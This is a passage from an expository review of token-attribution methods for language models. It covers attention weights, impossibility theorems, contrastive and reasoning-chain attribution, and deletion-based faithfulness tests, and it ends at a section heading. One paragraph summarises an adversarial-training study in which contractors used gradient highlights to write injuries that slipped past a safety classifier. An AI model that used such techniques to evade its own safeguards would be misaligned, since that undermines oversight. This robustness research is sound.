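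Surgery on attention weights is possible, despite the claim that it isn't. A program can overwrite the weights without changing any earlier value, as Jain and Wallace did. Later values do change, but they have to, because the weights affect the output through them. Woodward's account rules out interventions that affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable, but it doesn't require everything between cause and effect to stay fixed. Under that stricter rule, a switch could not cause a lamp to light, because flipping it also changes the current in the wire.

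Researchers now base methods on such interventions. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes causal analysis of neural networks as systematically varying a model's components and studying the effects. Its main tool, the interchange intervention, copies a component's value from a run on one text into a run on another, so the inserted value is one the model computes for some text.

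Grimsley and colleagues' warning is partly right. Reading an attention weight can't establish a cause, because it isn't an experiment. Changing the weight tests the effect of the weight rather than the word. Someone who wants to know whether a word caused a prediction can change the word and rerun the model, since that change is made before any layer has processed the word.

### A theorem about precisely stated tasks

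*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that popular saliency methods can fail completely at tasks people use them for. The theorem covers every method that is complete, in the sense given earlier, and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

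The tasks concern how the model behaves on inputs close to the actual one. One task is to find out whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of getting a loan. Another is to find out whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all.

A model with one feature shows what goes wrong. Completeness alone fixes the score, which must be f(x) − f(x′). Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline x′ = 0, and consider three models:

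| Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 0.5 | Output at x = 1 | Score | Output just around x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Rising |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Falling |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Flat |

Each model follows straight lines between these points. All three get a score of 0, so a user can't tell from the score whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. More generally, the proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, because its function can bend further from the input, towards the baseline. When there are many features, the proof uses models that depend on a single feature near the input.

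Now suppose a user sees only the scores and must decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let r₁ be the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable model that rises, and r₂ the same for models that fall. The theorem states that, whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

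The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions made of a few linear pieces, as the set of ordinary ReLU networks does. Finally, it assumes that the user knows nothing about the model except the scores. If the user knew that the model was linear, they could work out the slope from the score.

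Trained networks may not behave as badly as the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examine averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that under certain conditions the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the curve more than a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

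None of these experiments used text, where a user is more likely to ask about replacing a word than about slightly changing its embedding. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. But some questions about text don't concern nearby behaviour, such as how to divide the difference between the real output and the baseline output among the tokens. A complete method does this by construction.

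The theorem supports naming the task first because the better method depends on the task. The plain gradient always correctly shows whether a tiny change to a feature affects the output, while integrated gradients and SHAP may be no better than guessing. But the gradient is the wrong method for dividing up a total. Chaszczewicz similarly concludes from the history of saliency, attention and explanations for graph networks that no method she reviews is reliable for every task.

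A user with a precise task often doesn't need a saliency method. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the user can instead run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the question is whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. Their formula implies that five random trials would have a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features vary together, to roughly 20,000 for ten features. Many questions about text need far fewer. A developer who suspects that a classifier of biographies relies on gender can swap "he" and "she" in 1,000 biographies and count how many predictions change.

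The goal also determines whether a ranking of features should be faithful to one model or stable across training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time, because equally good models can rely on different features. If "dull" and "boring" always occur together, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on "dull" and the next a classifier that relies on "boring". A developer debugging one of these classifiers wants the ranking that is faithful to it. Someone who wants to learn which words generally signal a bad review needs a ranking that doesn't change with every training run.

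### Has attribution helped anyone?

Critics object that attribution has rarely taught developers anything new about their models. The scores for one text show which of its words mattered there, not how the model will treat very different texts. A developer might also find the same words by reading test examples and noting which words go with which outputs. On this view, even when the scores are accurate, finding the most relevant tokens may not be worth much unless it serves some further purpose.

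*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) provides an exception that even critics accept. The researchers' classifier had to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained it on those mistakes. A writing tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradient norms. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each lowered the classifier's score.

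The tool cut the average time needed to fool the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13, and from 44 minutes to 26 for a classifier already trained on such attacks. The gradient norm suits this job because the contractors wanted to change the output. But Ziegler and colleagues didn't test the highlights separately from the list of replacements. The list came from trying actual words on the classifier, and this direct testing may account for much of the gain.

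In some recent projects, users evaluate the explanations. *CafGa* (2025) lets people choose which pieces of a text receive scores, from single words to whole paragraphs. Ten people used it to build explanations, and in 64% of later comparisons, participants rated the explanations built by people as the most helpful. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) showed participants six examples in which GPT-4.1-nano had generated or summarised code, with a score for each feature of the input. The participants judged both usefulness and faithfulness. Their judgments of usefulness are informative, but if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge faithfulness by looking, their judgments of faithfulness measure plausibility instead.

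*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a system for people who would struggle to read a heatmap. A second language model receives the heatmap and a short summary of its highest scores, then writes an explanation in prose. This makes attribution more accessible but adds another possible source of error, since the prose must match the scores, which must themselves match the model. The paper tests this added step by checking the written explanations for faithfulness.

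Ratings are suitable evidence if the goal is to make explanations clear or satisfying. If the goal is to find a model's errors, Ziegler and colleagues' measure is more convincing because it is the time people took to find an error.

### Two recent applications

Two recent studies that use token attribution state their goals clearly enough for a reader to check whether the method fits. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked how models represent the costs of missing a patient who will develop diabetes and of flagging one who won't, and whether those costs affect the models' decisions. They gave four models descriptions of 768 patients, asked them to rate each patient's risk as HIGH or LOW, and varied the cost ratio stated in the prompt.

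For one patient, they also made attribution maps at three layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each score is the dot product of the vector at a token's position and the gradient of the log-odds of HIGH against LOW. That output suits a choice between two answers. The maps fit the study's questions less well:

- In the middle layers, the vector at "148", the patient's glucose level, also contains information from earlier tokens, so its score is not the contribution of that number alone.
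- After the last layer, only the vector at the final position feeds the prediction. Every other position gets a score of zero, so the minimal attribution that Liu and colleagues report there would appear whatever the model had learned.
- The maps compare a prompt that states no costs with one that calls the two errors equally costly, so they can't show how the model handles unequal costs.

Liu and colleagues call the maps illustrative in the appendix, although their discussion section refers to attribution "across all the patients". The main findings don't depend on the maps. In every model, a simple test of the internal vectors could identify which error the prompt described as worse. Liu and colleagues also tested the decisions directly, by changing the prompt to describe each error as worse. But the decisions shifted in the correct direction for both errors in only two of the 12 combinations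 of model and wording.

The goal in *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) is to shorten prompts without making the answers worse, and the user is anyone who pays by the token. The program scores each token, keeps the highest-scoring 80%, 60% or 50% in their original order, and sends them to a large model. The scores come from GlobEnc or DecompX, two attribution methods for transformers. Both run on a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, not on the model that answers the prompt.

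That substitution saves money, but the scores then describe the wrong model. Raiyan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the harm from deleting low-scoring tokens, but the proof assumes that a token's score limits the harm of deleting it from the large model's prompt, which they acknowledge they did not test. Their comparison with random and lowest-scoring tokens gives some indication of whether the assumption holds. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored about 96% on both tasks with full prompts.

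| Tokens kept | Sentiment, 50% kept, GlobEnc | Sentiment, 50% kept, DecompX | Maths, 80% kept, GlobEnc | Maths, 80% kept, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 93.2% | 64.1% | 72.4% | 85.0% |
| Random | 88.6% | 89.3% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| Lowest-scoring | 62.6% | 69.6% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

On the maths problems, both methods clearly identified tokens that o3-mini needed. On sentiment, GlobEnc beat random selection by about five points, but the half of the prompt that DecompX ranked highest did much worse than a random half, and also worse than the half it ranked lowest. Raiyan and colleagues note that earlier work had rated DecompX the better of the two attribution methods. So a method can describe BERT more faithfully and still be a poor way to shorten prompts for another model. Attribution also wasn't always the best way to shorten prompts. LLMLingua-2, a compressor trained on GPT-4's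 compressed texts, kept o3-mini's accuracy on the maths problems at 92% with the same share of tokens.

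## What else must be specified when the model generates text?

Suppose a developer follows Bastings and Filippova's advice to settle on a goal, and wants to find out why a language model put an invented fact into its summary of a document. The developer runs a saliency method on the invented word. The method gives most of the credit to the words the model wrote just before it, and little to the document. These scores don't support the conclusion that the document had nothing to do with the mistake. Nguyen, who gives this example, calls drawing that conclusion the self-attribution fallacy.

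The problem arises because a language model reads its own output. If the prompt is x and the model writes the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole text is

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The words before the invented fact helped the model predict it, so a method that credits them is working correctly, but the developer wanted to know about the document.

### Five choices

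Nguyen's main example is a model that receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and writes "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" because an adjective that follows them must be masculine. The word "black" in the prompt is the reason the adjective means black. Integrated gradients gives most of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est" when it scores both the prompt and the words already generated, and to "black" when it scores only the prompt.

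The Attribution Contract is Nguyen's name for a statement of five choices that fix the question:

- the score, meaning the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what stays fixed, meaning the tokens that remain in the input at their real values while the method varies the others
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole sentence
- the generation process, such as writing from left to right
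- the tokens that may receive credit

| | Which earlier words predict "noir"? | Which prompt words explain "noir"? | Which prompt words explain the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens |
| What stays fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
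| Process | Left to right | Left to right | Left to right |
| Tokens that may receive credit | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Prompt | Prompt |

For the invented fact, Nguyen recommends the settings in the middle column, which keep the summary so far fixed and assign credit only to the document. The choice of settings affects the remedy, because credit on the model's own words points to the way it generates text as the problem, while credit on a passage in the document points to that passage.

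But keeping the earlier words fixed can hide a passage's indirect influence. Suppose a confusing passage led the model to write "The company was founded in", after which it would have made up a year whatever the document contained. The passage caused the mistake by leading the model to write those words, but a method that keeps them fixed attributes none of the mistake to the passage. Explaining the whole sentence would include the passage's effect on those words, but would mix it with effects unrelated to the year.

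*DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for reasoning models, states these choices explicitly. It runs the model once with the original prompt and once with selected prompt tokens replaced by end-of-sequence embeddings. The response is the same in both runs, and the score measures the probability the model assigns to a chosen part of it. Each prompt token gets a positive or negative share, and the shares add up to the change in score between the runs.

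### How much the choices change the result

Nguyen tested the effect of these choices with the language model OLMoE-1B-7B and 120 questions from a public dataset. The model answered in at most 16 tokens, and Nguyen explained the logit of each answer token using integrated gradients with a zero baseline. When all earlier tokens could receive credit, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution, the question received 25%, and the system prompt, a general instruction that precedes the question, received 10%. The other 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it to the beginning-of-text token, which is an attention sink.

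The 29% figure is specific to short answers. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) tracked attribution over longer continuations and found that the prompt dominated at early and middle positions, while the share attributed to the model's own text grew steadily.

Nguyen then kept the model's own tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt. This changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, where 1 means identical, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens were the same.

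The order of the remaining tokens changed because keeping the model's own tokens fixed changed the path that integrated gradients followed. Deleting the model's tokens from the list of scores would not have reordered the rest. In the earlier example min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, let a be a prompt token and b a token the model wrote. Integrated gradients gave each of them 0.5, but if b stays at 1 along the whole path, a gets 0. Gradient×input and leave-one-out give a the same score whether or not b is kept fixed, because they never change a and b together. For those methods, keeping a token fixed only removes it from the list.

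The choice of score mattered about as much. Rankings based on a token's logit and on its log-probability had a correlation of 0.57. A word that raises all logits equally gets credit only when the score is the logit.

Attributions for log-probability and probability agreed even less, with a correlation of 0.47, although log-probability always rises with probability. Plain gradients would rank the tokens identically for both, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, a factor all tokens share. But this factor changes along the path of integrated gradients, so points where it is high count for more in the attributions for probability.

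Numerical error may account for some of these differences, because integrated gradients was unreliable on OLMoE. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feedforward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. As the embeddings move from the baseline to their real values, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. The gradient doesn't capture the jump, so the scores no longer add up to the total change in output. On 60 questions, the median gap between the scores' sum and the total change was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200.

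When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Reports should therefore also state whether the experts were kept fixed. The rankings were informative despite the gap. For 91% of the answer tokens, removing the highest-ranked input tokens hurt the prediction more than removing random ones, and this difference was only weakly related to the size of the gap.

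Masked diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over many rounds, in no fixed order. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a researcher can ask both which prompt words led to "Paris" and in which round the model settled on it. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores the prompt tokens separately for each round. The method compares the model's internal vectors with and without the prompt while keeping the words generated so far fixed. A negative score means a prompt token worked against the words the model had filled in.

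### Why this word and not another?

Even for a single next word, "why did the model write this?" can be too broad a question. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the text "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Gradient×input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking". They therefore explain the difference between the model's outputs for the predicted word and for an alternative, which they call the foil:

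score(i) = ∇ᵢ(f_target − f_foil) · xᵢ

A token that adds equally to the logits of two words has no effect on the difference between them. If "from" adds 3 to the logits of both "barking" and "crying", and "dog" adds 2 to the logit of "barking" alone, then "from" contributes more to the logit of "barking", but only "dog" contributes to the difference. In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it didn't predict "walking".

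Contrastive scores were tested on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The word that determines which is grammatical, here "Katherine", should get a high score. Contrastive scores identified such words better overall in both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, while ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. The advantage tended to be larger when the determining word was further from the prediction.

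Contrastive scores only slightly improved people's ability to predict GPT-2's output. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 gave the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient×input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had given the wrong word the higher probability, their accuracy with the contrastive version was 52.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

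The user also has to choose the foil, and each foil gives a different explanation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies errors on realistic benchmarks, takes the foil from the model's ten most likely tokens at the point of failure, using the highest-ranked one that would have led to a more correct continuation. If there is none, the researchers check the top ten tokens of a stronger model from the same family, and if that fails too, they pick a token by hand. Contrast also works with methods that follow the computation inside the model. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) scores each input token by how much it adds to the difference between the logits of the predicted token and the foil.

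### One word, the whole distribution or the model's confidence

The score doesn't have to concern particular words at all. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues define three scores that share one formula. Let h be the model's final vector, which it multiplies by a matrix to get the logits, and let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the embedding of token i. Then

score(i) = ‖vᵀJᵢ‖,

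where v is the direction of change in h that the user cares about:

- In Semantic Scope, v is the row of the output matrix for one chosen token, so the score is the gradient norm of that token's logit.
- In Fisher Scope, v is the direction in which a small change to h alters the whole probability distribution the most.
- In Temperature Scope, v is the direction of h itself. Lengthening h multiplies every logit by the same factor, which concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens, so the score measures the effect on the model's confidence.

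A toy model shows how a token can matter for one of these questions but not another. Given the text "The guest, Alex, said that", the model can predict only "he", "she" or "it". The vector h holds the logits of "he" and "she", which are both 2, and the logit of "it" is always 0. The probabilities are about 47%, 47% and 6%. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number. Raising the number for "guest" raises both logits in h, because a guest is a person. Raising the number for "Alex" raises the logit of "he" and lowers that of "she" by the same amount.

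| | Change in logit of "he" | Change in logit of "she" | Semantic Scope for "he" | Fisher Scope | Temperature Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "guest" | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| "Alex" | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |

The two tokens affect the logit of "he" equally. But "Alex" shifts probability between "he" and "she" without making the model more confident overall, while "guest" makes the model more confident without shifting probability between them. Fisher Scope's score of 0 for "guest" is slightly misleading, because "guest" also reduces the 6% chance of "it". The score leaves out this effect because the method keeps only the most important direction. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, that direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, yet including up to 255 more directions hardly improved deletion test results.

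Liu and colleagues compared the scores with integrated gradients and a form of gradient×input on six models and two datasets. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how much the correct word's log-probability fell. The best of their three scores significantly beat the best of the older methods in 10 of 12 cases, by about 2% to 12%. The best score was always Fisher or Temperature Scope, neither of which uses the correct word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the most likely words depend on the same tokens that shift the whole distribution. If so, a user can explain an open-ended answer without first picking a word to explain.

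They recommend Temperature Scope when the model predicts the next number in a series. The model in their example spread its probability over about 20 nearby numbers, so explaining only the logit of the correct number would ignore most of the prediction. They base this recommendation mainly on how easy the resulting maps were to interpret, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

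### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the answer then depends on the prompt largely through that reasoning. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a task in which Qwen-3 8B had to find several linked facts in a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%. When they ranked the input tokens alone, the top tenth contained 26% of the important ones if the model answered directly, but under 10% if it reasoned first. These figures come from a single example, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it usually is.

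*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes a remedy called CAGE. It applies an ordinary saliency method to every piece of text the model generated, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest so the scores for each piece add up to one. It then multiplies the scores along each route from the answer back to the prompt and adds up the products.

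Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "A box holds 6 eggs" and "Ann buys 4 boxes and gives away 5 eggs". The model writes "6 × 4 = 24" and then "24 − 5 = 19". Let the scores be:

| | First prompt sentence | Second prompt sentence | "6 × 4 = 24" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for "6 × 4 = 24" | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Direct credit for "24 − 5 = 19" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Total credit for "24 − 5 = 19" | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |

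The first sentence's total is 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.47. If we simply ignored the credit on the model's own step, the first sentence would have one sixth of what remained, although the answer depends on it. With all the scores in a matrix A, whose rows for the prompt are zero, the totals for every piece of text are

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where each higher power covers routes with one more step.

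Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using two Llama and two Qwen models. They counted how many relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE raised this figure by an average of 40% across five underlying methods. The average gain was about 87% for the two that delete or replace sentences, but only about 9% for the other three, which include integrated gradients. The measure assumes that all relevant sentences should receive roughly equal credit, but a faithful method might divide the credit unequally. In deletion tests on the same problems, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average.

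The multiplication assumes that the answer used the same part of each step that the prompt sentence helped to produce. If the answer used only the number 24, but a prompt sentence mainly affected how the model worded the step, that sentence would still get credit for the answer. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction rather than an account of the model's internal computation. CAGE also drops negative scores, which hides any sentence that counted against a step. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) combines direct and indirect routes in a similar way for models that reason about images.

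CAGE is slow for long texts because it runs the saliency method once for every generated piece. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, handles a whole stretch of text in one pass. Within an attention head, a source token has the same value vector whichever position attends to it, so FlashTrace can add up the attention weights from all positions in the stretch and multiply the value vector by the total once. It scores the token by how much the stretch's summed vector would shrink without this contribution. A second pass explains the reasoning, with each reasoning token weighted by its score from the first pass. FlashTrace then multiplies the input scores from the second pass by the share of credit that the reasoning received, and adds them to the input scores from the first.

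FlashTrace took under 20 seconds for 5,000 generated tokens, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes. On a task with a chain of six variable assignments hidden in other text, it ranked 66% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of input tokens, compared with 20% for the best alternatives.

It is less clear that the second pass is responsible for these gains. On questions that require several facts, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.127 without the second pass and 0.128 with it. A stricter version of the score improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. The test may partly explain these results, because it measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, while the attribution explains the answer, so the two differ in one of Nguyen's five choices. Scoring the answer alone, with the reasoning free to change, would better test whether tracing credit through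 the reasoning helps.

Pan and colleagues also describe cases where FlashTrace fails. When the evidence is spread over many tokens, no single token stands out, and formatting tokens can get scores that are too high. Vectors that point in opposite directions could also cancel when the program adds them. In these cases, Pan and colleagues advise treating the scores as a rough guide to the important regions.

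### Which choices apply to attention weights?

Attention weights aren't computed for a particular output, so there is no score to choose. As Ding and colleagues pointed out for translation, the weights are the same whichever next word is being explained, so they can't be used to answer a contrastive question either. It also doesn't matter which tokens stay fixed, because the weights come from a single run in which nothing is varied.

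The user can still choose a position, or add up the attention weights over a range of positions, but this selects a step in the generation rather than a word. It is also easy to choose the wrong position. When "noir" follows "est", the model predicts "noir" from the vector at "est", so the weights used for that prediction are the ones at "est". The weights at "noir" are used to predict the token after it.

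The generation process matters as much for attention as for saliency. A left-to-right model adds a new set of weights with every token, and a diffusion model computes new ones in every round. The user also has to decide which tokens can receive credit, since the model attends to its own words as well as to the prompt. Large weights on "Le chien est" can lead to the self-attribution fallacy just as easily as a saliency map can. Unlike with integrated gradients, leaving out the model's own words and rescaling the remaining weights doesn't reorder the prompt tokens, but it also leaves out any influence that passed through those words.

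Attention can also be used to trace credit through the reasoning. Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with several methods, one of which multiplies attention weights by integrated gradients, which supply the target that attention weights lack. FlashTrace uses attention weights together with value vectors, but compares them with the model's internal vectors rather than with the probability of a word. Pan and colleagues therefore describe its scores as showing how much information moves from a token into the answer, not how much the token changed the answer.

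## Can deleting tokens show which method is faithful?

Much of the evidence for Jacobian Scopes, CAGE and FlashTrace came from deletion tests. If a method has found the tokens a model relied on, removing them should change the output more than removing other tokens. Researchers can run this test on any model and any text without knowing beforehand which tokens the model relied on, so it has become the most common way to measure faithfulness. But the result also depends on how they remove tokens, how many they remove, and how the model reacts to damaged text.

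### Four ways to score a deletion

The *ERASER* benchmark defines two measures for classifiers. If p(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the text x, and r is the set of highlighted tokens, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction weakens without them, and low sufficiency, because the model makes nearly the same prediction from them alone. Both values depend on how many tokens count as highlighted, so *ERASER* averages each over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

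*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses two other measures for generated text. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the model's response when the k highest-scoring tokens are removed. The linear datamodeling score takes every token's score into account. Researchers delete many random sets of tokens, and each time they add up the scores of the remaining tokens and measure the probability of the response. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and probabilities.

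Suppose a classifier gives "A dull film" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Method D scores the three words 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and method F scores them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Words left | Probability of "negative" | Sum of scores, method D | Sum of scores, method F |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull film | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A dull | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| dull | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| film | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
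| A film | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If each method highlights one word, method D picks "dull" and method F picks "film":

| | Method D | Method F |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 |
| Top-1 drop (higher is better) | ln(0.90 / 0.40) = 0.81 | ln(0.90 / 0.80) = 0.12 |
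| Linear datamodeling score (higher is better) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Method D does best on all four, but its linear datamodeling score is not perfect. Method D gives "A" a positive score, although adding "A" to "film" lowers the probability from 0.45 to 0.40. Adding "A" to "dull film" raises the probability, so no single score for "A" could be right in both cases. When tokens interact like this, a low linear datamodeling score may result from giving each token a single score rather than from a fault in the method.

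### Texts with holes

Removing words can change the output just because the altered text is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier recognised 76.7% of the pictures in ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But classifiers trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original classifier failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on such pictures.

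Comparing a method with random deletion of the same number of tokens removes part of this problem, since random deletion also produces strange texts. But the two sets of texts may not be equally strange. Removing a verb damages a sentence more than removing an adjective, so a method that tends to pick verbs could look faithful merely because its deletions do more damage. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that most evaluations delete tokens or replace them with fixed values, and argues that the altered texts should resemble the training data.

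Hooker and colleagues' remedy, called remove and retrain, is to replace the pixels that a method ranks highest in both the training and test images, train new classifiers from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. The basic methods they tried, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking on this test.

But retraining shows what information the data contain rather than what the original model used. In an example that Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining, only four of 16 features carried information about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held steady with it. The original model did rely on those 12, because all 16 features contain the same source of noise and a least-squares model uses the uninformative features to cancel that noise in the other four. So the test without retraining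 gave the right answer about that model.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, applied retraining to text. They tested four measures, including attention, on eight datasets, with recurrent classifiers and the transformer RoBERTa. Each measure's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids repeated retraining by training the model on masked texts from the start, so that masks are no longer unfamiliar. It also checks that each masked text still resembles the training data. Because this approach requires training the model, it doesn't help people who want to explain an existing model as it is. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that remove-and-retrain tests are also persistently biased towards blurry attribution maps.

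Redundant words, like "dull" and "boring" in the earlier example, would mislead the test even if every altered text looked natural. Highlighting only "dull" gives perfect sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of 0, which an irrelevant word would also get. Retraining doesn't solve this, because a new model can learn to use whichever word is left. Madsen and colleagues therefore remove tokens in steps and recompute the scores each time, so a method can find "boring" once "dull" is gone. But their test evaluates a series of rankings for ever shorter texts, while a user normally sees only the first ranking.

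### Results from older classifiers

*ERASER* compared attention, gradients and LIME on seven datasets. The attention weights came from a single layer on top of a recurrent network, which in five of the seven cases read its input from BERT. Three of those five show the pattern in comprehensiveness:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
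| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Gradients had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five, so the choice of metric often changed which method came out ahead. Attention also matched human highlights better than gradients did on six of the seven.

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six datasets, but it also computes its scores by removing words and measuring how the output changes, much as the test does. This advantage is clearest for leave-one-out, which removes each token in turn and records the drop. If the test also removes one token in the same way, no other method can achieve a larger drop. Such a result would reflect the similarity between the method and the test, so it would not show that other methods describe the model less faithfully.

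Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, show that this advantage isn't automatic. They didn't test attention, but they compared several saliency methods on three kinds of network, including BERT. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with mask tokens in steps of 10% and computed the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. A lower area means that performance fell faster. These are the results for BERT:

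| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, length of the product | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient times input, average of the product | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

Leave-one-out did little better than random on two datasets and much worse on the film reviews. It deleted tokens by setting one embedding at a time to zero, whereas the test replaced many words at once with mask tokens.

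The table also shows how much the results depend on the way a vector is turned into one number. Multiplying the gradient and the embedding entry by entry gives a vector. Averaging its entries ranks the tokens exactly as the dot product in gradient×input does, and did no better than random. Taking the vector's length instead gave some of the best results on the two datasets with short texts. Only some versions of the gradient-based methods therefore support Atanasova and colleagues' conclusion that these methods are the most faithful. For BERT on film reviews, no method clearly beat random.

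### Soft deletion, and how scores can inflate themselves

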